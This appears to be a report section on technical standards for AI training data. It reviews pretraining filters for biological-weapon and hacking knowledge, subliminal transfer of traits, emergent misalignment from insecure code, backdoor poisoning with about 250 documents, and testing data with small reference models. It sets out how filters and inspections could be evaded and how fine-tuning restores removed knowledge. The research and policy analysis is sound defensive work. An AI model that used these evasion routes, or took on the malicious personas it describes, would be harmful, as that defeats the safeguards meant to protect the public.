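Delays are also a problem outside emergencies. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that committees controlling access to human genetic data can take months, and that scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary and nearly impossible to appeal. Guaranteed deadlines would help if the committees had enough staff to meet them. Secure environments are also expensive, so the proposal calls for public funding to help small laboratories use them.

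### An illustrative specification sheet

The sheet below is an illustration. No standards body has proposed it, and the 5 percent limit and the date are placeholders.

| Property | Limit | Reference test | Tolerance | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size in tokens | *empty* | count with one named tokenizer | zero | more data can make a model more capable |
| Near-duplicate documents | at most 5% of documents | MinHash with fixed settings | zero | models can reproduce repeated passages |
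| Latest collection date | 31 December 2025 | *empty* | *empty* | keeps out text from later AI models |
| Machine-generated text | *empty* | *empty* | *empty* | can pass on another model's abilities |
| BDL-3 and BDL-4 data | none | *empty* | *empty* | could help a model design a more dangerous virus |

Size has a good test but no limit, because no one has identified a token count at which a dataset becomes dangerous. The duplication row is complete, but a developer could easily evade it by removing every duplicate and then training on the same dataset many times, so the standard would also have to limit repeated use. The date row has no reference test because an inspector would have to rely on the developer's logs.

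A limit of zero for hazardous virus data is easy to write but difficult to enforce. A fuel laboratory that finds no chlorine can state the smallest amount its instrument would have detected. The equivalent for a dataset would be the smallest number of hazardous documents that a search would reliably find, which depends on how well the search recognises them.

Eight of the fifteen cells for limits, tests and tolerances are empty, including five of the six for machine-generated text and hazardous virus data. A committee that wanted to publish soon would be tempted to start with duplicates, which would give it a reproducible standard that did little about the most serious risks.

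### Why an error rate is not a tolerance

A classifier's error rate can't stand in for *R* in the tolerance cell for hazardous data, because it measures how often the classifier disagrees with an answer key, while *R* measures how far laboratories disagree with each other. Two laboratories that run the same classifier on the same files will normally get the same result, so *R* could be almost zero even if the classifier were wrong about millions of documents.

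A chemist can check a sulphur test against a sample made by weighing out a pure compound, but a classifier for hazardous text has to be checked against labels that people write, and they may disagree. Suppose two expert panels read the same 1,000 documents. Panel A marks 100 as hazardous and panel B marks 130, with 80 documents on both lists. A classifier that matches panel A perfectly has no errors by A's labels. By B's labels, the same classifier misses 50 of the 130 hazardous documents, or 38 percent, and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones.

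Even careful experts can disagree about whether a paper is hazardous. One may see no harm in a paper on weakening a virus for a vaccine, while another notices that it explains which mutations make the virus stronger. The danger may also depend on what else is in the dataset, since two papers that are harmless on their own can be hazardous together.

A standard could avoid the problem by defining hazardous text as whatever a named classifier flags, just as flash point is defined by the apparatus used to measure it. But a flash-point test exposes the fuel's vapour to a flame, while a classifier responds only to wording. If the classifier were public, a developer could rewrite a document until it passed without removing the dangerous information. If it were secret, honest developers could not check their data before training.

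Another option is to measure the disagreement by having several panels label the same documents independently, using the same written instructions, as fuel laboratories do in a blind trial. The spread of their results would give a genuine *R* for the hazardous share. The organisers would have to add known hazardous documents to the sample. If 1 document in 100,000 were hazardous, each panel would need to read about 300,000 randomly chosen documents for a 95 percent chance of finding even one. If the panels still disagreed widely, the committee would need clearer instructions or a narrower category.

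Narrow categories are easier to write for laboratory data than for ordinary text. Two reviewers could probably agree on whether a file contains more than 1,000 measurements of how strongly proteins from a listed virus family bind to human cells. They would not have to judge how dangerous the file was, because the committee would have done that when it wrote the rule. The rule would reduce the danger only if models need that kind of data to gain the dangerous ability, which Bloomfield and colleagues present as a hypothesis for further testing.

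## Whether controlling the content of data controls the model

A ban on hazardous documents makes a model safer only if the model cannot learn the same things some other way. Researchers can test this by training two models that differ only in their data and comparing what the models can do. Such experiments cost far more than examining a dataset, and few groups have published any.

### Removing biology from pretraining

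*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. By the usual formula, each run took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, far less than the largest runs of the time. They trained one model on all the data and, for the others, removed documents on subjects related to biological weapons. They defined those subjects by a public test of relevant but harmless biology, so the experiment used a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

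The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in. This step took little compute and cleared about 92 percent of the pretraining data. A classifier could then read the rest and restore the harmless documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list caught, about 8 percent of the documents, much of it probably ordinary biology. Running both stages took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores a finer method, which removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document.

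The standard test has four choices per question, so random guessing should score 25 percent, but O'Brien and his co-authors found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and they also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

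The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, and some failed here even when the new text came from Wikipedia. The filtered models still substantially resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps.

That is a strong result compared with other safeguards, but the attack was small: it used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took roughly 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and his co-authors concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain than computing power, since producing the public test and its documents cost more than $200,000.

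### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, which removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. A model trained on all the data answered 33.7 percent of weapons-related questions correctly, and a model trained on the filtered data answered 30.8 percent correctly. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering cut the margin above chance by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

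The difference is much larger than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each score, and the filter caused no significant drop in general science, code or prose. But even the unfiltered model scored poorly on the subject, so the experiment gives only weak evidence about how filtering would affect a model that would otherwise score 80 or 90 percent.

Choosing the filter was difficult. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. The best classifier on these examples was a large model given a written definition of harm, which scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines missed documents and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on everything, so the researchers tried using it to recheck only the documents that the small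 one had flagged. In actual pretraining, filtering with this combination slightly increased the trained model's weapons knowledge.

Chen and his co-authors suspect that real web documents differ from their test examples. A standards committee that saw only the F1 scores would probably have chosen the large model as its reference test. It would have had good laboratory evidence for that choice and discovered the problem only by training a language model.

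Some developers already filter their data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it removed harmful content, with a focus on hazardous biology, from the pretraining data of an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). O'Brien and his co-authors found several similar statements from other companies, but none gave precise details of what the company had removed, how much, or how it had judged the result.

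### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The result for a much larger model is less encouraging. In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

Moonshot noticed that the model got better at breaking into software as this training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the ability to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It also trained a version with both left in, for comparison.

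The test asks a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, and allows three attempts at each. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

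Without the cuts, the extra training raised the score by 57 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This comparison may understate their effect, because a test on which models score around 90 percent leaves little room for differences between them. Measured by failures, the effect was larger, with the share of tasks the model could not solve doubling from 9.5 to 19 percent. Even so, the released model was far better at hacking than its predecessor.

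Moonshot wanted only to avoid a freely available model advancing the limits of AI's hacking ability. The released version scored lower than DeepSeek's open model and, by Moonshot's account, lower than the best closed models. A rule meant to keep hacking ability at K3's level would have failed.

### How an ability survives

The most obvious difference between the biology and hacking experiments is when the filtering took place. O'Brien and his co-authors filtered the data from the start, while Moonshot began with a model that had already finished pretraining, so K3 still had whatever it had learned about security by then.

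A model can hardly work out which mutations a particular laboratory found in a virus unless it has read about them, and few documents contain that information. Finding a flaw in a program depends much more on understanding programs in general, and a developer who removed every document about hacking would still leave millions that explain how memory, networks and operating systems work. In reinforcement learning, the model can also discover methods by trial and error.

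In its description of GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering, Anthropic warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. A specification could prevent such an ability only by also forbidding much of the related useful data. Preventing hacking this way would remove a large part of what makes a model good at programming.

Behaviour may be even harder to filter than knowledge. O'Brien and his co-authors discuss two other groups who removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving. They suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise information and can develop from almost anything. This hypothesis fits both sets of results.

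A user can also supply the missing information. O'Brien and his co-authors wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented the models from using the abstracts. But combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every safeguard the researchers tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

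Someone who can find a document for the model can also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is persuasive when a beginner could answer the question from one abstract, but less persuasive when a strong model can read fifty technical papers and turn them into instructions.

The researchers also tried replacing the missing knowledge with falsehoods, using biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be wrong. This often raised the filtered models' scores. They think the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better. If so, even a low score on the test partly reflects how well the model guesses.

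### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these filters look for documents on a forbidden subject. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. A researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
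2. Software discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. The researcher fine-tunes a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
4. The researcher asks the student to name its favourite animal.

After training only on numbers, the student names cats far more often than before. Cloud and his co-authors found that a teacher could pass harmful tendencies to a student in the same way. A distilled dataset could therefore contain no hazardous text, meet every limit in a data specification and still change how a model behaves.

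In the original experiments, the effect depended on the two models having the same initialisation, meaning the same starting parameters. A simplified version of the theoretical argument shows why. Let θ stand for the parameters that both models start from, and suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes them to θ + Δ. If the change is small, the teacher's output on a number prompt differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η sets the size of the step. The overlap between that change and the teacher's is

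Δ · η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = η|*J*Δ|²

Because a square cannot be negative, any prompt on which the trait changes the teacher's output at all will move the student partly towards the teacher, even if the prompt has nothing to do with cats. The argument would not apply if the student had started from different parameters, because Δ would then describe changes to a different set of numbers.

Later experiments found that a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested many pairs of small models, mostly with 160 million parameters. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. The table shows how often a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal, and how much the probability rose in those cases.

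| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise (percentage points) | Largest rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same initialisation, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different initialisation and order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

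The typical effect between unrelated models is tiny, but the last column contains some large exceptions. A rule requiring the teacher and student to come from different models would greatly reduce the risk without removing it. It would also be expensive for a developer who uses one version of a model to write training data for the next, because the rule would have to cover versions of the same pretrained model, between which traits pass most easily.

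The effect is fragile in other ways. Nief and his co-authors found it only when they fine-tuned a small set of added parameters, a common technique called LoRA, and not when they adjusted the whole model. Tang and her co-authors did get the effect when they trained a whole model, so LoRA is not essential. The effect in Nief's study also depended on the instructions placed before the question. In one experiment, a student answered "wolf" about 50 percent of the time with the instructions it had seen in training, but only 13 percent with none, compared with about 9 percent before training. An inspector who used different instructions could therefore miss the trait.

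### Looking for the hidden signal

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced most of the signal to a few positions in the text where teacher models with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the effect in earlier experiments, which suggests an easy way to clean a dataset.

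Tang and her co-authors found that this would not always work. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then filled new lists with random numbers in the same proportions. The order of the numbers carried no information, but the new lists still produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in their smaller models, though only 5 to 36 percent in a larger family of models.

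A person who reads the lists will not detect the preference for cats, but a model may be able to. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make a given dataset most probable. The true instruction should fit best, because it produced the data. The average loss on the datasets was 0.410 with the instruction to love cats or another animal, and 0.523 with no instruction. Their method, SALVE, finds a string of numerical inputs that lowers the loss, then asks the model to express it in words and keeps the sentences that fit the data best.

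SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while none of the seven more conventional search methods ever did. This is probably the best answer so far to the claim that no inspection can reveal a hidden trait, and SALVE could become a kind of reference test. However, the main experiments used the same model that had generated the data, and an inspector with a dataset of unknown origin would not know which model to use. SALVE also recovered traits from some datasets that had no effect on a student model trained in the usual way. A dataset that failed the test would therefore carry a trait, but a particular student might not acquire it.

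A specification would also have to cover more than text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained only on its own answers, and a second model, acting as a judge, scored each one. The student still picked up the judge's hidden trait. Someone inspecting the training text would have found nothing the judge had written.

### Narrow data with broad effects

Data with visible flaws can also affect a model's behavior far outside the data's subject. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests whose answers contained security flaws. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

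*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on insecure code did not make the model malicious when the dataset presented the code as educational. A test that counted security flaws could give the same result for that dataset and for the one without the educational framing, which did make the model malicious.

Wang and his co-authors at OpenAI extended the result to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. A model trained to give bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so an inspector would need a mechanic's knowledge to spot the worse dataset.

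The researchers traced the change to patterns in the model's internal activity that they associate with a "toxic persona". Artificially strengthening such a pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it improved the fine-tuned models' behavior. One explanation is that the model had learned about malicious characters during pretraining, and the bad advice led it to answer as one of them. Changing the pretraining data may not prevent this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Tice and colleagues that compared models pretrained on four versions of the data, all of which became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning.

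The effect is less general than the first reports suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original rate of 20 percent came from eight questions selected after the fact, and that a list of 48 fixed in advance gave 6 percent. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found a decline in all four models it tested, and the two whose sizes are public also have more than 200 billion. If large models are more susceptible, tests on small ones could understate the risk in frontier training.

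Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late, after a model had learned most of the task. In one run, a DeepSeek model had gained 93 percent of the skill after 8 of 40 steps with no significant misalignment, but it was clearly misaligned by the end. Whether the dataset was harmful therefore depended on how long the developer trained on it, so a limit on its content would also need a limit on its use.

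It is unclear how easily a developer can repair the damage. Wang and his co-authors fully suppressed the misalignment with about 200 good examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally quick recovery, but it depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned again.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that a misaligned GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to the eight standard questions after it was trained on 10,000 examples of helpful and honest behaviour. It still gave bad answers to two of the eight when they came with instructions that resembled the original coding data.

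### Very small quantities

Someone may also put harmful documents into a dataset deliberately. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many such documents it takes to implant a simple unwanted behaviour, producing gibberish under a particular condition. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

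For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens. EN 590 limits sulphur by concentration, so a refiner can blend a sulphurous fuel with a cleaner one until it passes. Adding clean data to a training set would lower the concentration of such documents but not the harm they do. A limit would have to apply to their total number in the whole training set, because a developer who combined ten datasets with 30 such documents each would exceed 250 even though each dataset was safe on its own.

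It would also be hard to check. Diesel mixes evenly, so a few millilitres can stand for a tank, but an inspector who samples documents has to be lucky enough to draw a bad one. If a share *p* of the documents is bad, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of *n* is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 95 percent gives *n* ≈ ln 20 ÷ *p*, or roughly 3/*p*, the same rule as for the sacks of animal feed. The table applies this rule to datasets that each contain 250 bad documents.

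| Documents in the dataset | Share that is bad | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | one in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 250 million | one in a million | 3 million |
| 10 billion | one in 40 million | 120 million |

The sample is always 1.2 percent of the dataset, so it grows with the dataset and soon becomes too large for people to read. At one minute per document, one person would need about 28 working years to read 3 million documents.

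The inspector must also recognise the bad documents in the sample. An inspector who recognises only half of them has to double the sample to 6 million documents, and one who recognises one in ten needs 30 million. An inspector who does not know what to look for may recognise none, much as the laboratories in Singapore missed the chlorinated compounds that were not on their list.

A computer can scan the whole dataset, which removes the sampling problem, but it still has to recognise the bad documents. A classifier would flag far more harmless documents than bad ones, but a developer could delete everything it flags. In these experiments, catching 60 percent of the 250 bad documents would have left 100, too few to implant the behaviour.

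The experiments do not show that 250 documents could teach a model something complicated. A simple habit seems to need far fewer examples than a body of technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, fine-tuning on more than 24,000 biology documents did not fully restore the missing knowledge. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened an implanted behaviour. They tested only models far smaller than Kimi K3.

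### What filtering is still good for

Supporters of filtering can accept most of these findings, because they think filtering is useful if it makes misuse harder, even if it doesn't prevent it. Someone who wants to restore an ability has to find suitable data, assemble it and train the model, and many people who would ask a chatbot a dangerous question could not do that. In *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, researchers from Anthropic and Stanford used filtering to remove medical knowledge from a 1.8-billion-parameter model, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The effect on medicine was equivalent to cutting training compute 7,000-fold. This figure measures how much the filter slowed learning during pretraining. Restoring the knowledge afterwards with a small, well-chosen dataset could take much less compute.

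Filtering training data is most valuable for open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, monitor users and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Those protections are easy to remove once anyone can download the parameters, but to undo filtering done before training, a user has to train the model on the missing material.

Several imperfect safeguards can also be more effective together. If one stops 90 percent of attempts and a second, independent one stops 90 percent of the rest, only 1 percent succeed. O'Brien and his co-authors found that filtering and circuit breaking complemented each other against several kinds of attack. The calculation overstates the protection when one attack defeats both safeguards, as the researchers' combination of fine-tuning and supplied documents did. When a model runs on a company's own servers, however, users cannot freely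 fine-tune it, and the company can add other checks.

O'Brien and his colleagues see a use for a filtered model's ability to learn from documents supplied by the user. A company could train one model without the hazardous material and let approved scientists connect it to a restricted library. This would give vaccine researchers the help they need while leaving anonymous users with a model that has much less hazardous knowledge.

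These are good reasons to require filtering for some subjects, especially where the knowledge is specialised and comes from few documents, but weaker reasons to treat the filtered data as a permitted input and skip further checks on the model. Filtering also helps less when people can easily obtain what was removed. If the removed papers are all on the public web, anyone trying to restore the knowledge mainly has to collect them, so the biosecurity data levels and a pretraining filter would work better together than alone.

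## Small reference models as a test of data

The Anthropic researchers trained a language model on the filtered data, and only then learned that their most accurate classifier was not the best filter. Training a model can reveal properties of a dataset that reading it does not. This approach resembles the cetane test, which rates diesel by how it ignites in a standard engine. A laboratory could train a small model, called a reference model, on any dataset using a fixed recipe and then measure what the model had learned.

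Developers already use small models to choose training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu et al., 2025) describes this as routine for data teams at frontier AI companies. Those teams mostly want to know which dataset will produce the most capable model, whereas a regulator would want to know which datasets will produce a dangerous one.

### The procedure

1. A committee fixes the architecture and size of the reference model, the number of training tokens, the training settings and the evaluation.
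2. It also fixes the number of random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the starting parameters and the order of the documents, so each seed produces a slightly different model.
3. The laboratory draws a random sample from the developer's dataset and trains one model on it for each seed.
4. It does the same with several reference datasets. One is clean, and the others are copies of it with known quantities of hazardous documents mixed in.
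5. It puts the same questions to every model, averages the scores over the seeds, and finds which reference datasets the developer's dataset falls between.

Suppose models trained on the clean dataset answer 26 percent of the hazard questions correctly, rising to 29 percent with one hazardous document in 10,000 and 35 percent with one in 1,000. If models trained on a developer's dataset answer 32 percent correctly, that dataset ranks between the two mixtures, much as a diesel sample ranks between two blends of cetane and isocetane.

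A dataset could score 32 percent without containing any document that an expert would label hazardous. The laboratory would be measuring what a model learned from the data, so it would not need expert panels to agree on every document. The laboratory could also detect papers that look harmless individually but are dangerous together, provided that the questions covered the danger and the model could learn it.

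### Ranking datasets by quality

The method is best established as a test of quality. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) sets up a competition in which the training recipe stays the same and only the data change. Entrants select documents from a pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, or add their own, then train a model with standard code and run it on 53 tests. The organisers trained 416 models as a baseline. They found that people's judgements of document quality were of limited use in choosing good training data, which is a reason to test data by training a model instead.

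The competition has five scales. For ten ways of preparing data, the organisers compared results at the three smallest scales with results at the fourth. A correlation of 1 would mean that the small models' scores tracked the larger models' scores perfectly.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Hours on one H100 | Correlation with the fourth scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 | 0.838 |
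| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 | 0.956 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 | 0.982 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 | – |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 | – |

These correlations are high, and the test takes little compute. With five seeds and three datasets (the developer's and two for reference), a laboratory would train 15 models. At the second scale, that would take 3,600 GPU-hours, or about nine days on 16 H100s. However, even the largest scale uses about 900 times less compute than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

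In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably small models show which of two datasets will produce a better large model. They trained 1,050 models, covering 25 datasets and 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds for each combination. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at 1 billion parameters. Models with 150 million parameters, which take about 2 percent as much compute, ranked about 80 percent of pairs correctly. They therefore ranked about 60 of the 300 pairs wrongly, compared with the 150 expected from guessing.

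The accuracy of the rankings depended heavily on what the researchers measured. Small models could hardly solve any programming problems, so their scores were of little use for comparing datasets. When the researchers instead measured the probability a small model assigned to the correct solution, the rankings were correct about 80 percent of the time for programming too. The same change did not help with mathematics.

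*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) got better results from the same models. Patel and colleagues gave each model worked solutions and measured how often the next token was among the model's top five predictions, giving more weight to common tokens. This measure ranked over 85 percent of pairs correctly with about a hundred-thousandth of the larger models' compute. A regulator could use the same technique to test for hazards, since a model may be able to follow a written dangerous procedure before it can produce one. But someone would have to write the dangerous procedures and keep them secure. Patel and colleagues also have not shown that the technique can select data for difficult reasoning tasks.

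Testing data with a fixed training recipe can also mislead. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a dataset, one with more duplicates removed. A slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, reversed which version produced the better model. Developers normally tune such settings to their data, so the researchers ranked 23 datasets using small models and again using larger models tuned separately for each dataset. The correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones.

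A committee could therefore specify a low learning rate for the reference model, as the cetane standard specifies the engine's speed. It would have to check that a low rate also works when testing data for hazards, because a model trained this way learns less and might not acquire enough dangerous knowledge for a laboratory to measure.

### Predicting unsafe behaviour

In 2026 researchers began to extend the idea to safety. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) used 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and flattery. They asked AI systems to forecast which datasets would make the five strongest models misbehave. The researchers scored the forecasts by how often a case with misbehaviour got a higher predicted risk than one without, so guessing would score 0.5.

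Three leading AI systems scored between 0.57 and 0.64 when they were given only a sample of the data and a description of the model. Their scores rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when they were also told how the same data had affected weaker models. Most of the improvement came from the first weaker model, and using more than about seven did not help.

Another method did better, scoring 0.801, without training any model on the dataset in question. An AI auditor read part of the dataset, and a simple formula combined the auditor's assessment with the target model's earlier behaviour and how common each kind of misbehaviour was. This result is evidence against relying on reference models alone, but each dataset had only 1,000 examples, and a pretraining dataset can have ten million times as many documents. Chen and colleagues also measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions. When they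 used their forecasts to clean a real dataset, models usually did better on those questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

Some evidence also comes from pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports a method that adds reflections on safety to the pretraining text. Models trained this way had the lowest attack success rate at all four sizes tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, so an experiment on the smallest model would have pointed to the same method as one on the largest.

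Choosing the better of two datasets is easier than deciding whether either is acceptable. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicts, before fine-tuning, how often a model will give unsafe responses afterwards. For two harmless-looking datasets, it predicted rates of 52.1 and 47.25 percent, and the actual rates were 44.85 and 41.85 percent. The predictions ranked the datasets correctly, but a limit of 45 percent would have rejected both on their predicted rates, even though both actual rates were below it. A test using a small reference model would likewise need to be calibrated against larger models before it could be used to set a limit.

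### An acceptance rule

Suppose a committee allows a dataset to raise the reference model's hazard score by at most 3 percentage points above the score it gets when trained on the clean dataset. Different seeds give scores with a standard deviation of 1 point. Laboratories also differ consistently, perhaps because of their chips and software, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. These figures are invented, but the one for seeds is plausible, since Magnusson and colleagues found that seeds alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 2 points on ordinary tests.

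If a laboratory trains *n* models on each of the two datasets, the standard deviation of its result is

σ = √(2 × 1² ÷ *n* + 0.8²)

The 2 is there because the scores for both datasets vary. As in fuel testing, *R* is about 2.77σ and the margin is 0.59*R*.

| Seeds per dataset | *R* (points) | A single result proves failure | Developer is 95% sure of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | above 5.7 | at 0.3 or lower |
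| 5 | 2.8 | above 4.7 | at 1.3 or lower |
| 20 | 2.4 | above 4.4 | at 1.6 or lower |

Using five seeds instead of one narrows the margin considerably. Using 20 takes four times as much compute as using five but narrows it little further, because extra seeds do not remove the differences between laboratories, just as repeating a fuel test in one laboratory does not.

The committee would also have to decide whether to give developers the benefit of the doubt. Under the fuel rules, a regulator with five seeds could reject a dataset only if it scored above 4.7. That leniency is tolerable for water in diesel, but for help with biological weapons the committee could instead require developers to show a result of 1.3 or lower.

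The limit of 3 points still needs a justification. Chen and colleagues set theirs by fine-tuning each model on six harmless datasets and measuring how much its behaviour drifted anyway. They counted a change as misbehaviour only if it was statistically significant and exceeded

average drift + *K* × standard deviation of the drift

They chose *K* for each model so that at most about 5 percent of harmless cases would exceed the limit. This is a good way to avoid rejecting ordinary data, but it does not establish how large a change is dangerous. That depends on what a much larger model would do with the same data.

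### Abilities that small models lack

The cetane engine ranks fuels usefully even though modern car engines run faster and inject fuel at much higher pressure, because fuel ignites in hot, compressed air in both. A small model, however, may not show the behaviour the laboratory wants to measure at all. It would then give the same result for every dataset, just as an engine too cold to ignite any fuel gives the same result for every sample.

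In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. Models with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when these made up between 10 and 25 percent of the training data, but began to learn them above 30 percent. At 20 percent, longer training did not help, even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. As model size increased, the share of biographies remembered jumped abruptly from almost none to most.

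The researchers attribute this to a small model's limited capacity, which reduces loss most when used on common material. A model learns rare facts only if it is larger or the facts appear more often. Hazardous documents are usually a tiny share of a dataset, so a reference model might not learn them when a frontier model would. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may give "little to no predictive signal" about small bodies of knowledge. They also found that the share of the data needed for a model to learn such knowledge falls predictably as models grow, so a laboratory could train several sizes and extrapolate.

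Emergent misalignment is harder to extrapolate from small models to large ones. Among open-weight models, insecure code consistently caused it only in very large ones, so a test on a reference model with 1 billion parameters would probably have passed the dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein found that three other models became misaligned with one seed but not with another, so a laboratory that used a single seed could pass or fail the same data by chance.

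Even the ranking of two datasets can change with model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 passes over a set of Wikipedia-based text than with 24, but the reverse was true at 80 million parameters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared unfiltered web text with five filtered versions. The filtered versions were better for small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text. Mohri et al. estimate that unfiltered text would become the best choice for a full-sized web dataset at around 10³⁰ operations. That is 10,000 times the American reporting threshold, so this reversal is not an immediate problem for frontier training.

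*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some safety trends can also reverse as models grow, which makes small models less reliable guides. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that removing medical text became more effective as models grew, but warns that very large models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples a filter missed. In that study, existing medical tests showed no effect until the models were fairly large.

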